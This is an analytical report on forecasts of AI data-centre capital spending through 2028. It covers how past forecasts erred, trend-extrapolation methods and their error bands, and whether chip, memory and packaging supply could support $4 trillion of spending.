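| S&P Global Ratings, August 2026 (Gibson) | AI infrastructure | Credit rating models | Over $1.3 trillion | – | 3.1 |
| Consensus, 2026 (Vanguard) | US hyperscalers | Average of analysts' forecasts | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 3.6 |
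| Lee and Greenbaum, April 2026 | Worldwide chips, data centres and power | Scaled up from expected Nvidia sales | $1.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 4.0 |

Even if spending is $1.5 trillion in 2027, it would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 in one year to reach $4 trillion in 2028. The fastest recent growth is a factor of 2.06, TrendForce's estimate for 2026. The nine companies are adding a little under $500 billion to their yearly spending in 2026, and the 2028 increase would have to be $2.5 trillion, about five times as large.

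This comparison somewhat overstates the growth needed to reach $4 trillion, because TrendForce's total leaves out neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses. If those buyers spent $500 billion in 2027, the worldwide total would be about $2 trillion, and it would have to double in 2028 to meet the forecast.

That is possible, but customers other than hyperscalers would have to roughly double their spending in 2027. They bought $40 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter it reported in August, which at Huang's prices corresponds to about $240 billion a year once buildings and power are included. Adding their spending to the hyperscalers' would count some of it twice where hyperscalers lease capacity from neoclouds.

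A worldwide total of two trillion dollars in 2027 is conceivable if TrendForce is right and smaller buyers expand even faster than the nine companies. Spending would then have to double again in 2028 to reach four trillion. The fastest growth in any of the forecasts that reach 2028 is 21%, in Lee and Greenbaum's model.

### Why guidance stops short, and what forecasters have to gain

Companies seldom publish spending forecasts two years ahead, partly because they don't know what they will spend. Late deliveries can push spending from one year into the next, as happened when Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October. Publishing a forecast also makes it more awkward for managers to change their plans. US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that come with suitable warnings, and Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) opened with such a "safe harbor" notice. A company's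 share price can still fall if it misses its own forecast.

Companies' contracts extend further into the future than their guidance. Alphabet reported $1.08 trillion in commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Some of that may not be capex, and the total isn't broken down by year, so it's unclear how much falls in 2028. Still, it suggests that Alphabet has already committed to some of its 2028 spending, even though it hasn't given a figure for 2027.

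Recent share price moves give companies a reason to keep quiet about plans for large spending increases, such as a doubling in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading on October 28, and Meta's fell nearly 7% the day after its results. Oracle's rose more than 12% after it said that its capex would peak and that it would limit outside financing, as Eastmoney reported. Other news contributed to these moves, including weak growth in Google's search business, which Gerut cites as a worry for investors.

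Companies also have reasons to announce big plans. A hyperscaler that promises more capacity may win cloud customers, and one that commits early may get chips and electricity before its rivals. Suppliers such as Nvidia benefit from high expectations too, though Nvidia knows more than most about what its customers have ordered.

Analysts have good reason to stay close to company guidance, because one who strays far from it and turns out wrong takes the blame alone. Before Alphabet gave a spending figure for 2026, analysts' forecasts were about $60 billion below the midpoint of the range it then announced. By July their consensus had reached $187.8 billion, within Alphabet's range at the time of $180 billion to $190 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet then raised the range to its present level, which is presumably above all but a few of their estimates.

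Companies have given almost no guidance for 2028, so analysts' consensus for that year is weak evidence in either direction. Investment banks earn fees when hyperscalers sell shares and bonds, which might make their analysts optimistic. But that bias would raise forecasts, so it can't explain why the 2028 forecasts are so far below four trillion dollars.

The agreement among forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on analysts' estimates. Vanguard's chart shows the analysts' consensus, Goldman Sachs's economists build on analysts' capex projections, and Lee and Greenbaum use Wall Street's estimates for Nvidia. If analysts as a group are too cautious, all three forecasts will be too low.

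New guidance should soon answer part of this question. Alphabet announced its 2026 spending figure in early February 2026 and will probably do the same for 2027. For the hyperscalers to double their spending from Vanguard's figure of $777 billion, their 2027 plans must total about $1.55 trillion, including roughly $400 billion from Alphabet.

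## How earlier forecasts of AI spending turned out

Nearly every forecast of 2026 spending was too low, most by a quarter to a half. The exception was Epoch AI's trend line, which should end up within a few percent of the outcome. This is some evidence that extrapolating trends predicts spending better than analysts do, but it comes from a single boom. The same trend line reaches about $3 trillion of worldwide spending in 2028, short of $4 trillion.

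### Forecasts for 2026 and the outcome

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for the hyperscalers, a reasonable stand-in for the final figure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, according to Fitzgerald. Goldman Sachs' economists estimate worldwide AI investment at $1 trillion, and the bank's narrower model based on Nvidia's sales gives $765 billion. The errors below are percentages of actual spending, so a forecast of $50 billion is 50% too low if companies spend $100 billion.

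In April 2025, Jander's *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* forecast that hyperscaler capex would fall by 20% to 30% the following year. Jander's firm, Futuriom, tracked Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose capex was heading for more than 22% of revenue in 2025, compared with 11% to 16% in the previous four years. If that share fell back to 16% while the companies absorbed what they had bought, capex could fall by as much as 27% if revenue stayed flat, and by less if revenue grew. Instead, the four US companies in the group are on course to spend about 75% more in 2026 than in 2025, which makes the forecast 54% to 60% too low.

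The Swiss bank UBS was more optimistic. In November 2025, its *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* raised the bank's forecast of global AI capex in 2026 from $500 billion to $571 billion, which is 43% below Goldman Sachs' figure of $1 trillion. But UBS estimated 2025 spending at $423 billion, about what the hyperscalers alone spent that year, so its figures probably include less than Goldman Sachs' do. Compared with the narrower figure of $765 billion, UBS's forecast was 25% too low.

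In January 2026, *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast of $539 billion in AI capex for 2026, up 36% from 2025. The article doesn't name the companies included, but its 2025 total is close to what the hyperscalers spent. If the forecast covers those companies, it was 31% too low. Bank of America also expected 36% growth, on a wider count, and JPMorgan had predicted 30% in October, according to Fortune (2025).

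Goldman Sachs' $539 billion may have been a consensus of analysts' estimates rather than the bank's own prediction. In December, Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gave the analysts' consensus for 2026 as $527 billion. Ben Snider, the strategist whom Edwards quotes, also relied on consensus estimates elsewhere that month, as Fortune (2026) reported. Based on past technology booms, the December article also suggested that the hyperscalers might spend up to $200 billion more than the consensus, or $727 billion in total. That upper figure was only 6% too low.

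In February, Epoch AI published a spending forecast of $770 billion, which it got by extending its trend of roughly 70% growth a year. That is 1% below Vanguard's estimate. The companies' own plans at the time pointed to slower growth and were further off. Fitzgerald's table of guidance from around then adds up to about $640 billion for four companies, some 12% below what they now expect to spend.

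Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compared the trend with first-quarter accounts. The five companies spent $156.1 billion, and the trend gave $155.1 billion. Extended to the third quarter, the trend gives about $203 billion for all five. By Fitzgerald's count, four of them alone spent more than $210 billion, using their own definitions of capex, so the year may end somewhat above the trend. *AI infrastructure spending forecasts compared*, from Software Strategies Blog, a personal blog that collects figures from a dozen forecasters, adds up the five companies' expected ranges to between $750 billion and $830 billion. If spending falls in that range, Epoch AI's forecast will have been between 3% too high and 7% too low.

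*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called these rough back-of-the-envelope numbers. He assumed that investment would double each year and expected the cost of the largest training clusters to triple.

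The forecast for 2026 was 50% too low, or 35% on the narrower count, even though many readers had thought these numbers wildly high. Wall Street analysts were further off. *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) reports that in September 2024 they expected the largest technology companies to spend $284 billion in 2026, which was 61% too low. Kindig runs an investment firm and owns Nvidia shares, so she has an interest in showing that forecasts are too cautious, but the estimates come from Goldman Sachs and the data firm FactSet.

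| Forecast | Date | Scope | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Worldwide AI investment | $500 billion | $1 trillion | −50% |
| Analysts (Kindig) | September 2024 | Largest technology companies | $284 billion | $730 billion | −61% |
| Futuriom (Jander) | April 2025 | Five companies, including Alibaba | 20% to 30% fall | 75% rise (without Alibaba) | −54% to −60% |
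| UBS | November 2025 | Worldwide AI capex | $571 billion | $1 trillion | −43% |
| Goldman Sachs (Edwards) | January 2026 | Probably the hyperscalers | $539 billion | $777 billion | −31% |
| Epoch AI | February 2026 | Five hyperscalers | $770 billion | $777 billion | −1% |

In Aschenbrenner's table, AI investment doubles each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4 trillion in 2029. Investment actually reached $1 trillion in 2026, a year earlier than he projected. If it doubles annually from there, it will reach $4 trillion in 2028, twice his original figure for that year.

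Rising prices explain a small part of the errors, since a forecast that got the number of machines right would still have been too low. Kindig notes that Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 plan to cover more expensive memory chips, and the Software Strategies Blog reports that Microsoft attributes about $25 billion of its planned spending to higher component prices. Together, these amounts are about 6% of the hyperscalers' total.

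### How far forecasters revised their numbers in 2026

Forecasters responded by raising their estimates, and they raised the distant years most. One example is the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, which counts capex for all data centres, not just AI. In August 2025, its *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025) forecast spending of $1.2 trillion in 2029. Steady growth of 21% a year implies about $680 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2028. By spring 2026, the firm expected spending to exceed $1 trillion that year.

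Dell'Oro Group's forecast for datacentre capital spending in 2030 was $1.7 trillion in early 2026, as Fibre Systems reported, and more than $3 trillion in August. Its *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* attributes the increase to higher guidance from hyperscalers, higher projections of available power capacity, and higher commodity costs. Dell'Oro also suspects that some buyers ordered early in 2026 to avoid price rises, which would have brought forward spending from later periods.

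Gartner, another research firm, raised its 2030 forecast for servers, storage and networking equipment by 58% in a single quarter, from $1.36 trillion to $2.16 trillion. It raised its 2026 forecast by only about 7%, so most of the revision came from faster expected growth after 2026, roughly an extra 10% in each of the four years. IDC raised its narrower forecast for 2029 by 42% in nine months. These comparisons come from the Software Strategies Blog, which calculated the older Gartner figure from the size of the published revision.

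S&P Global also raised its forecast in *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026), but it expects the annual market to pass $1 trillion only by the end of the decade.

A forecast that can change by more than half in three months was weak evidence, and the new number may not be much better. But a long run of upward revisions suggests that forecasters adjust too slowly, so further increases are more likely than not. If they took in all the available news at once, they would revise down about as often as up.

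Analysts also tend to wait for companies to announce their plans before revising forecasts. In early 2026, Google, Amazon and Meta announced combined capex plans of about $505 billion, 36% above the $371 billion that analysts had modelled, according to Kindig. Within a week, analysts raised their estimates for Nvidia's revenue by about $90 billion. If companies announced cuts, forecasts would presumably fall just as quickly.

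Even the raised forecasts don't reach $4 trillion in 2028. The highest forecast in the Software Strategies Blog's comparison is Citi's, at $3.8 trillion of worldwide AI capex in 2030. If spending grew at a constant rate from $1 trillion in 2026 to Citi's 2030 figure, it would be about $1.9 trillion in 2028.

### If analysts were too low, is the trend right?

Goldman Sachs found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied spending growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times. The consensus for 2026 was also much too low. Three large misses in a row might seem to justify ignoring analysts and extending the trend.

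But these three years were part of one upswing, so they aren't three independent tests. Whatever made analysts underestimate spending in 2025 was probably still present in 2026. The forecasts for 2026 were also all tested against a single outcome. If companies had cut their budgets that year, Jander would have looked prescient and Epoch AI's number would have been far too high.

The table uses Vanguard's series to test extrapolation over a longer period. Each year's forecast assumes that spending will grow as fast as it did the year before. The last column shows roughly how far off the consensus was in the years for which Goldman Sachs' articles and Edwards give a figure.

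| Year | Spending if the previous year's growth repeated ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Error of the rule | Error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 177 | 159 | +11% | |
| 2023 | 193 | 154 | +25% | |
| 2024 | 149 | 241 | −38% | −23% |
| 2025 | 377 | 416 | −9% | −31% |
| 2026 | 718 | 777 | −8% | −31% |

The rule easily beat the analysts in 2025 and 2026. It did worse than them in 2024, when it projected the previous year's dip forward and missed the start of the boom. Its forecasts for 2022 and 2023 were too high. Extrapolation works well in the middle of a boom and badly at turning points, though the table contains only one full turn.

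Two-year forecasts are harder. The same rule, applied two years ahead, would have been 55% too high for 2023, 3% too low for 2024, 65% too low for 2025 and 24% too low for 2026. Growth in a single year is a crude measure of the trend, and a line fitted to several years would swing less. But Epoch AI made its successful 2026 forecast less than a year ahead, and forecasting 2028 now is a different kind of task. Epoch AI describes the trend lines in a related analysis of capex and cash flow as "simple extrapolations", not all-things-considered forecasts.

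The analysts' two-year record is better evidence for four trillion dollars. As of August, the companies' guidance for 2026 was 2.6 times what analysts had expected in September 2024. If current forecasts for 2028 are too low by the same factor, the hyperscalers would spend $3.1 trillion that year instead of the consensus $1.2 trillion, and the whole world would spend $4.4 trillion instead of the $1.7 trillion implied by Goldman Sachs' economists.

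This is only one observation, however, and it comes from September 2024, when analysts expected spending to grow just 12% from 2025 to 2026. They now expect it to grow about 42% from 2026 to 2027, compared with the 20% growth they expected at the start of 2024 and 2025 and about 35% at the start of 2026, so there is less reason to multiply their forecasts by 2.6.

Extending the trend gives less than $4 trillion by 2028, so growth would have to beat the trend for two more years to reach that figure.

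### Research on extrapolation

The best evidence on long-run trends comes from technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. From each point in the past, they forecast costs in later years using only the data available by then. Each forecast used five yearly changes as input, which gave them more than 8,000 forecasts to check.

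Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift) and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Each forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average change for every year ahead. The important assumption is that shocks are permanent. If costs fall unusually far one year, the next year starts from the lower level.

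In a fitted exponential trend such as Epoch AI's, spending returns to the trend line after a good or bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk, in which such shocks have permanent effects, gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. They also cite earlier studies showing that error bands are too narrow when forecasters base them on how well a model fits past data. This is another reason not to treat the narrow interval around Epoch AI's growth rate as a range for 2028.

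In the random walk, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The *τ* term comes from new shocks that accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from having estimated the drift with error, and it grows faster because a mistake in the growth rate repeats every year.

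Farmer and Lafond concluded that trends in technology costs are fairly stable and that breaks in them are not common enough to make forecasting useless. But they studied costs, and capex can change more abruptly because a company can simply decide to cut it. They also found that technologies whose costs change faster have larger shocks. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost changes by 0.35 a year in logarithms has shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.29, not far from the 0.24 in the hyperscalers' capex.

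Studies of business and economic data support more caution about trends. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), Gardner and McKenzie argued that straight trend lines tend to overshoot beyond the near future, and proposed shrinking the trend at each step. If recent log growth is *b* a year and the damping factor *φ* is between 0 and 1, their method forecasts total log growth of *b* × (*φ* + *φ*²) over two years, instead of 2*b*. Damped trend forecasts were more accurate than undamped ones, particularly over longer periods.

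For AI spending, *b* is 0.54 at Epoch AI's growth rate. A damping factor of 0.9 lowers the forecast for worldwide spending in 2028 from $3 trillion to about $2.5 trillion, and a factor of 0.8 lowers it to about $2.2 trillion. There isn't enough data to say which factor is right. Damping would have made forecasts worse in each of the last two years, because growth sped up.

The M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, compared methods on much larger collections of data. The first used 1,001 series and the fourth, in 2018, used 100,000. Simple methods often did as well as complicated ones, damped trends were hard to beat, and averages of several forecasts usually did better than the typical forecast in the average. Averaging the trend's $3 trillion with the $1.7 trillion from Goldman Sachs' economists gives about $2.3 trillion for 2028. (For 2026, an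 average of Epoch AI's and Goldman Sachs' numbers would have been 16% too low, so averaging doesn't always help.)

Fast growth is also rare among large companies. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) studied US listed companies from 1951 to 1998. Only about 2% of large companies increased their sales per share by more than 48% in a year, and about 2% by more than 28% a year over five years. About 6.3% of all surviving companies beat the median sales growth five years in a row, twice the 3.1% expected by chance. For earnings growth, the share was 3.0%, about what chance would produce.

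The study doesn't cover capex, which can grow faster than sales for a while if a company borrows or spends a larger share of its revenue. It is still relevant because sales have to follow eventually. Chan and colleagues also found that analysts' long-term forecasts of earnings growth were too optimistic. Analysts have underestimated AI capex for three years, but their record of overestimating other things is much longer, so there is no general rule for adjusting their forecasts upward.

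### An error band for 2028

Farmer and Lafond's formula can give rough odds of a fourfold rise. From 2020 to 2026, the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of Vanguard's series were 0.30, 0.19, −0.03, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62. They average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Two more years of average growth would add 0.69, which doubles spending. If worldwide spending grows at the same rate as the hyperscalers', it would go from $1 trillion to about $2 trillion in 2028.

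The standard error of the two-year forecast is

0.24 × √(2 + 2²/6) ≈ 0.40

A fourfold rise is a log change of ln 4, or 1.39. That is 0.69 above the central path, or about 1.7 standard errors. Farmer and Lafond use Student's *t* distribution, which gives large surprises a higher probability than the usual bell curve does. They use it because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few years of data. With six changes, the chance of reaching $4 trillion under this distribution is about 7%.

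The second column repeats the calculation with only the three changes since 2023.

| | 2020–2026 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of yearly changes | 6 | 3 |
| Average log growth | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Central forecast for 2028 | $2.0 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 80% band | $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion to $4.0 trillion |
| Distance from the centre to $4 trillion, in standard errors | 1.7 | 1.9 |
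| Chance of $4 trillion or more | 7% | 10% |

The shorter period has a much higher central forecast but hardly better odds, because growth varied little in those three years, which makes the forecast band narrower. With only three observations, the choice of distribution matters a lot. The chance is 10% with the *t* distribution but would be 3% with a normal distribution.

Neither percentage is very reliable, because six observations are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Even if the yearly changes were independent draws from a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60. The chance of reaching $4 trillion is a fraction of a percent at the low end of that range and about 24% at the high end. For the three-year period, the plausible range is wider, from 0.05 to 0.56.

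The changes don't look independent either. Growth has risen every year since 2023, which suggests that one strong year makes another more likely. Farmer and Lafond have a version of the formula in which part of each shock carries over into the next year. If half of it does, the six-year estimate rises from 7% to about 10%. This correction widens the band but doesn't raise the central path, which is also too low if growth is speeding up.

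However, the series contains only one flat year and no crash, so a model fitted to it can't be used to estimate how likely a crash is or how deep it would be. The model also assumes that growing from $1 trillion to $4 trillion is no harder than growing from $100 billion to $400 billion, although the larger increase needs far more chips, electricity and money.

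## Whether enough chips can be made

By recent cost estimates, $4 trillion would pay for between 67 and 125 GW of AI data centres in one year, compared with roughly 30 GW in 2026. Their processors would need at least as many advanced silicon wafers as the world's factories made for all purposes in 2025. Chipmakers probably can't expand that much by 2028. One prominent analyst still expects spending to get close to $4 trillion, which could happen if prices keep rising or companies pay in advance for later years.

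### What a gigawatt costs

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, at New Carlisle in the US, cost Amazon and Anthropic about $35 billion for 1.1 GW, or $32 billion per gigawatt. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). TMTPost's *AI算力资本开支估算*, a Chinese analysis from August 2026, gives at least $40 billion per gigawatt.

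Estimates for Vera Rubin, the generation Nvidia began selling in 2026, are higher. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman of the server maker Foxconn estimated up to $47 billion per gigawatt. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated roughly $50 billion in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

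| Estimate | Hardware | Cost per gigawatt | What $4 trillion would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | New Carlisle data centre | $32 billion | 125 GW |
| Bernstein | Nvidia GB200 | $35 billion | 114 GW |
| TMTPost | Current systems in August 2026 | $40 billion | 100 GW |
| Foxconn (Mujtaba) | Nvidia Vera Rubin | $47 billion | 85 GW |
| Patel | Nvidia Rubin | $50 billion | 80 GW |
| Huang | Nvidia's newest systems | $60 billion | 67 GW |

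Computing hardware explains almost the whole gap between Bernstein's and Foxconn's figures for the cost per gigawatt. Bernstein estimated that a GB200 rack (a cabinet of servers that work as one system) costs $3.4 million, plus $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. Its $35 billion per gigawatt therefore pays for about 5,900 racks, with $20 billion going to hardware and $15 billion to infrastructure. Foxconn's gigawatt has 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, and also leaves about $15 billion for everything else.

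Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's figure, then $50 billion to $60 billion, already referred to future generations of its hardware, and Foxconn's numbers support this. New Carlisle is cheap partly because Amazon fills it with chips it designed itself, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether it covers all the power a site draws or only the power that reaches the computers. In its cost model for a typical US site, Epoch AI counts only the computers' power and assumes that the whole site draws 14% more. At that ratio, $47 billion per gigawatt of computers is $41 billion per gigawatt of total power. Epoch AI also assumes that the site uses grid electricity. A site that generates its own would cost more to build.

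Most systems on sale in 2028 will be Rubin or its successor, so 80 GW is a better guide than 125 GW. Each of those gigawatts would provide far more computing power than a gigawatt does today. In early tests with a single AI model, Rubin delivered 5.4 times GB200's performance per megawatt and 5 times its performance per dollar (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*).

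### What chipmakers would have to sell

Computing equipment makes up about 65% of spending in Lee and Greenbaum's model for Goldman Sachs, so spending of $4 trillion a year would include about $2.6 trillion of equipment. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. If Nvidia has three-quarters of the market, as Lee and Greenbaum assume, chipmakers together are selling equipment at a rate of about $570 billion a year. They would have to sell four and a half times as much to reach $2.6 trillion.

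Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, which would bring its fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from 70% to 75%. Growth of 75% would bring revenue to about $740 billion, including some $690 billion from data centres if their share of revenue stays the same. Goldman Sachs' model had only $496 billion for 2027.

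In that model, total spending is about twice Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia's guidance implies about $1.4 trillion of spending in 2027, near the top of the published forecasts. In August, Nvidia cited an expectation that the top five hyperscalers alone would spend $1.3 trillion that year. For worldwide spending to reach $4 trillion in 2028, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have to nearly triple in one year, to about $2 trillion. Another year of 75% growth would raise that revenue to $1.2 trillion and total spending to about $2.4 trillion.

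Demand might support more than that. Huang said in August that demand for Nvidia's chips was growing 100% a year (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026), and Kress said on 1 December that it still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but rental prices support the claim. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* quotes Kress as saying that the price of renting an H100, a chip that is several years old, had risen 20% since the start of 2026. Old chips normally get cheaper. Even if Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled in 2028 after growing 75% in 2027, total spending would be only about $2.8 trillion.

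Faster growth at Nvidia's competitors would raise that figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% from the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times that of the New Carlisle site.

Nvidia has been booking components years ahead, but not enough of them for $2 trillion of sales in 2028. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory, according to Jon Peddie Research, and had reached $390 billion by late October. Nvidia spends about a quarter of its revenue on making its products, so $2 trillion of sales would cost around $500 billion in one year, whereas the agreements run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first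 earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

Nvidia can buy more than it has committed to, though. As of August, only $87 billion of its commitments fell in fiscal 2028, according to TrendForce, but supplying the sales Nvidia now forecasts for that year would cost roughly $200 billion.

### The steps in making an AI chip

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. All of them print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A new chip factory typically takes two to three years to build and equip, so most of the new factories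 that could supply chips in 2028 are already under construction.

Patel calculated that making the chips for a gigawatt of Rubin systems would occupy about 3.5 EUV machines for a year. The processors need about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its newest, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. About 6,000 wafers from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to roughly 2 million passes. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year.

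At that rate, 80 GW would need 280 machines. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 in early 2026, and Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027. Chipmakers would have 400 to 450 at the end of 2027, and AI would need 60% to 70% of them. That is conceivable, but phones, PCs and ordinary servers need the same machines. Patel didn't account for the machines getting faster, which would lower AI's share somewhat.

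The supply of logic wafers looks tighter. By Patel's figures, 80 GW would take 4.9 million advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made only 3.2 million to 3.5 million in the twelve months that supplied chips for 2025. A cruder method is to scale up from 2025 spending. The four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of those wafers, or some 400,000, in a year when IDC counted $318 billion of AI servers and storage. At 2025 prices, $2.6 trillion would buy about eight times as much equipment, which would take 3.3 million wafers.

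*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of fast AI progress, assumes that TSMC's advanced lines will expand by about 15% a year. At that rate, world output of advanced wafers would reach about 5.1 million in 2028. For AI infrastructure spending to reach $4 trillion that year, AI's share of output would have to rise from an eighth in 2025 to between two-thirds and nearly all.

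Epoch AI concluded that packaging capacity and HBM limited production in 2025 more than wafers did, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both. Once AI companies buy almost all of an input, they can't get more by outbidding other customers and have to wait for new capacity. They could still outbid phone makers for logic wafers, but Patel doubts that they can do so for long, since Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer.

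TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. As the packaging shortage eased, memory ran short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026 and projects that the shortage will last through 2027. The four chip designers had some extra supply in 2025 because new US export controls shut Chinese buyers out of the market, but that was a one-time gain.

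TrendForce forecasts in a headline that the memory shortage will last "through 2028", while CIO Dive reports that Nvidia expects it to last until the end of its fiscal year 2028, which is in January 2028. If Nvidia meant its own fiscal year, the shortage would be over for nearly all of calendar year 2028.

At 2025 prices, $2.6 trillion of equipment would require about eight times as much HBM and packaging as in 2025, so output of both would have to double every year for three years. Packaging has grown that fast since 2023. HBM sales also roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, though part of that growth may have come from higher prices.

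| Input | Recent level | Expansion | Needed for $4 trillion in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (Patel) | 250–300 in early 2026 | 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, just over 100 a year by 2030 | 280 in use for AI |
| Advanced logic wafers (Epoch AI, Dean) | 3.2–3.5 million for 2025 | About 15% a year | 3.3–4.9 million |
| HBM (Epoch AI) | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Sales doubled in 2025 | Eight times the 2025 amount |
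| Packaging (Epoch AI) | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Nearly doubled in 2025 | Eight times the 2025 amount |

### More computers or more expensive ones

The number of wafers limits how many chips can be made, but not what buyers pay for them. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in volume, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but can't rule out that they reflect chance or a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips began.

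Computing power has grown faster than spending. Hyperscaler capex has grown by a factor of 1.72 a year. If total spending has grown at about the same rate, each dollar has bought about 45% more computing power every year. If spending doubled annually and that improvement continued, new computing power would have to grow by a factor of 2.9 a year, faster than it has since 2024.

Chip production wouldn't have to grow as fast as spending if prices rose, as TrendForce expects for 2027. The wider server market shows signs of this. EconoTimes cites IDC figures showing that worldwide server revenue was 52% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with only 15% more units, so the average server cost almost a third more. Dell's AI server revenue, however, doubled in a year mainly because it sold more machines.

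Part of the increase comes from more expensive components, above all memory. Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips have more memory, and Nvidia's B300 has twice as much as the H200. Longport, summarising Patel's March interview, reports that memory would account for 30% of large technology companies' capex in 2026.

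Nvidia has so far absorbed some of the increase. In August it expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year. To get back to 75% at the same costs, it would have to raise all its prices by about 14%. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. A 14% increase would add about $100 billion to its forecast sales that year, even if it sold no more chips than forecast.

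Rising prices alone probably won't bring AI server revenue to $2.6 trillion in 2028. If revenue and shipments each grew as fast in 2028 as TrendForce expects them to grow in 2027, the average server would cost twice as much as in 2026, but revenue would reach only about $1.8 trillion, roughly a third less than $2.6 trillion.

### Forecasts of computing capacity

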